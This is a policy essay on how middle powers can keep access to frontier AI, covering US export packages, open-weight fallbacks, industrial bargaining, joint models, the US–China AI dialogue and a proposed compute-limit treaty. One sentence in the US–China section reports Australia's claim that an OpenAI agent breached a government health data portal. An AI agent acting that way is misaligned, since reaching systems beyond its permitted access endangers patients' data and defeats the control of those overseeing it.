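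The United States offers its own version of assured access through the American AI Exports Program, which is meant to provide foreign buyers with complete packages, from chips to applications, and help with financing and export licences. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, reports in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) that the US government had received 78 applications from groups of companies by July. The packages cannot include Chinese open-weight models. A national champion such as Mistral could supply the model in its home country, but only with a special exemption. GPPi expects any American administration to use access as a reward and a threat for as long as American developers lead. A country that bought the whole package would get excellent technology but would find it harder to switch suppliers later.

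### Hosting an open-weight model

A government can keep running a downloaded model if a supplier cuts off access, but such models usually trail the frontier. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing and healthcare. This option depends on someone continuing to publish good models, and GPPi reports that Washington has debated restricting American companies' use of Chinese ones.

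In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) sees little point in a model that trails the frontier by a few months. He argues that a country is better off importing the best American models as long as the United States sells them. If it stops, he expects that followers will no longer be able to study or copy those models and will fall too far behind to matter. This argument counts against most national models as well as open-weight ones, but it doesn't account for temporary cutoffs. A hospital that loses its usual service for a month, for example, still needs a model that works, even if it is a year old.

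### What would a national model add?

A simple insurance calculation helps to compare a national model with a hosted open-weight one. Let p be the yearly chance of a cutoff, L the loss it would cause without a fallback, and r the share of L that a fallback avoids. The fallback is then worth p × r × L a year on average. If r₀ is the share for the open-weight model and r₁ the share for the national model, the national model adds

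p × (r₁ − r₀) × L

This has to exceed its extra yearly cost.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose losing every American service would cost a country $20 billion, and r falls by 4 percentage points for each month a fallback lags behind the lost service. An open-weight model seven months behind, roughly the Chinese lag in August 2026, would avoid 72 per cent of the loss. A national model four months behind would avoid 84 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the national model adds 0.10 × 0.12 × $20 billion, or $240 million a year.

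| Lag of the national model | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 months | $48 million | $240 million | $720 million |
| 2 months | $80 million | $400 million | $1.2 billion |

If the national model costs an extra $1 billion a year, it pays for itself only in the bottom right corner, and a developer that close to the frontier would cost far more. The top row is zero because a country with both models would use the better one. A programme with a few billion dollars would probably fall in that row.

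The answer changes if developers stop publishing good models. After a year without new releases, the downloaded copy would be 19 months behind and avoid only 24 per cent of the loss, while a national model still 12 months behind would avoid 52 per cent. The national model would then add $560 million a year at p = 10 per cent, and nearly $1.7 billion at 30 per cent. So a national model is mostly insurance against a cutoff that comes after open releases have stopped. This assumes that the national team could stay within 12 months without other developers' open models to learn from.

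In the sum, p is fixed, but a national model could change it. Washington would gain less by cutting off a country with a good fallback, though it might also punish an ally for building a competitor. A dispute that ended access to models could also stop chip deliveries, which would disrupt a national programme more than the use of a model that had already been downloaded.

Averages also understate what a cautious government would pay to avoid a rare disaster, just as households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. For an army in wartime, L can't really be measured in money. The calculation also leaves out what happens in a normal year, such as the skills a programme builds, the secrets it protects and any accidents its model causes.

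### Threatening to withhold supplies

Some middle powers make things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House uses it as an example of how a country can gain influence by specialising. The investor Judith Dada proposes that several countries with such strengths bargain together for access to American frontier models. Their combined strengths would include Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise, according to guywj's summary of her plan in *The Future's Not Set*.

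Carrying out the threat would be hard. Most of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt those two before it hurt the United States. ASML also makes the machines' light sources in San Diego, where the American government could block their export. Leicht warns that the United States could retaliate in other areas, such as tariffs, intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine. The threat is most believable when the demand is small, such as asking that Nvidia keep selling chips to Europe.

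### Is trading industrial strengths for access a trap?

A country could also offer its industrial strengths to American developers instead of threatening to withhold them. Leicht favours this because he thinks that middle powers need access to frontier AI but cannot afford to build it, and that American developers cannot deliver what they have promised with models alone. A model may propose a cancer drug, but someone has to test it and build the plant that makes it, and Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work. If American companies came to rely on their factories and laboratories, both sides would have a reason to maintain the arrangement. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

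Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said in August that Germany probably won't win on large language models but is very well placed in AI for machines and factories, according to *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026).

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, thinks the trade would leave Europe weaker. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) criticizes an essay by Leicht. She argues that the profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives, and that a factory that has built its work around one company's model no longer has any. A contract will not protect the factory for long, she argues, because circumstances change. She also fears that the model would absorb trade secrets, prices and correspondence that might not stay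 in Europe.

Caffarra's evidence is Europe's experience with American search engines and app stores, whose owners promised fair terms to the businesses that came to depend on them. *Europe 2031* imagines a continent in decline after losing access to the best models. Caffarra thinks this scenario implies that Europe must accept almost any terms for frontier access, and she disagrees. She points out that open-weight models have narrowed the gap.

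One AI supplier, Anthropic, has already moved into its customers' business. The Swedish start-up Lovable lets people build apps by chatting with an AI, and sends their requests to models from Anthropic and Google. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, report that images posted in April appeared to show Anthropic developing a similar app builder. Weeks later, Anthropic launched a legal product that competed with several of its customers. A machine-tool maker would be harder to copy than an app because it has factories and decades of know-how, but Caffarra worries that it would hand that know-how to its AI supplier.

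An invented example shows where the two disagree. A factory and an AI supplier can create 100 units of value by working together. Without a deal, the factory could get 60 with another model, and the supplier could get 10 elsewhere. If they split the remaining 30 equally, the factory gets 75. After five years of integration, switching is so expensive that the factory's alternative is worth only 20. At the next negotiation, they split the remaining 70 equally, and the factory gets 55.

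The factory's share therefore depends on whether it can still switch providers. Companies routinely enforce long-term contracts, so Caffarra exaggerates when she writes that they are almost never enforceable. But she is right about switching, and Leicht needs to answer that point. He partly concedes it, writing after the June order that no economic incentive truly binds the current American administration. The trade looks reasonable for a firm that keeps its data in its own systems and regularly tests a second model, but Caffarra's word "trap" seems fair for one that does neither.

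### Building one model together

Leicht also estimates that it would cost middle powers roughly $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model jointly, though he admits this could be well off. The largest item is $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them. That is 300 times as many chips as South Korea's frontier project would buy, although of an older type. Staff would cost about $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay without being able to offer valuable shares. Another $80 billion would be spent on keeping voters' support, for instance by subsidising electricity.

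Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer to protect their own relations with Washington. Governments would have to commit most of the money at the start, so that the United States could not easily persuade one of them to leave. The project would also need American chips and probably American coding agents in its first years, so it would be most exposed to a cutoff while it was still trying to reduce that risk. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, and he doesn't expect the project to happen.

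Since 2018, European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the planned AI gigafactories to CERN, but they will rent computing to many users rather than form a single laboratory. In November 2025, the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot scheme for AI in science, with €107 million, about 0.3 per cent of the think tank's figure.

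CERN is also an awkward template for sovereign AI, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory under the same rules could do valuable safety research, but it could not give an army a secret model.

Canada and Germany have gone further than most. In February 2026 they signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, under which they promise to cooperate but do not fund a joint frontier model. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is a more concrete step, though a commercial one. The C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise is about 1 per cent of Leicht's estimate. The merged company could become a useful supplier for both governments, but not a rival to OpenAI.

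Pooling has some safety advantages. Five countries that share one model have one set of weights to guard and can put their best testers on it. However, a joint project that reached the frontier would be a new competitor to the leaders and would add to the pressure on all of them to hurry.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement to limit or slow frontier AI development would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead and reduce the danger that one of them loses control of an AI system. The other alternatives accept that development will continue at the frontier.

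The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments described the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither description included a limit on development.

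Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

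Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

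Middle powers are outside this arrangement, though they can be victims too. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia could reasonably ask for the same warnings as China.

### A treaty to stop at a fixed limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has made a much more ambitious proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored data centres. The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence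 or make violations easier.

The small chip limit is meant to keep hidden clusters too small to be much use to a cheat. Each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 hidden chips would need three days.

Finding hidden chips is therefore the first problem of verification. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity, and inspectors could count new chips at the few factories that make them. The millions of chips companies have already bought would be harder to trace.

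Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips are doing, and tell a banned training run from ordinary use without seeing a company's secrets or a state's military work. Better training methods would also let violators do more with the same compute, so the limit might have to fall over time. Research is the hardest to police, since a new idea can fit on a sheet of paper. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

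Middle powers could help with several of these problems. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could record where chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips go. Britain could share its experience of testing models. Inspectors from countries that neither superpower sees as a rival might be welcome where American or Chinese inspectors would not be. Countries could also refuse to host data centres for anyone outside the agreement.

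Governments would have to accept the limits themselves. The first SEA-LION model, at about 4 × 10²² FLOP, would be legal if monitored. Each team in South Korea's contest could use 768 chips, which would pass the limit in about nine days. The country's planned frontier run would use several hundred times the limit.
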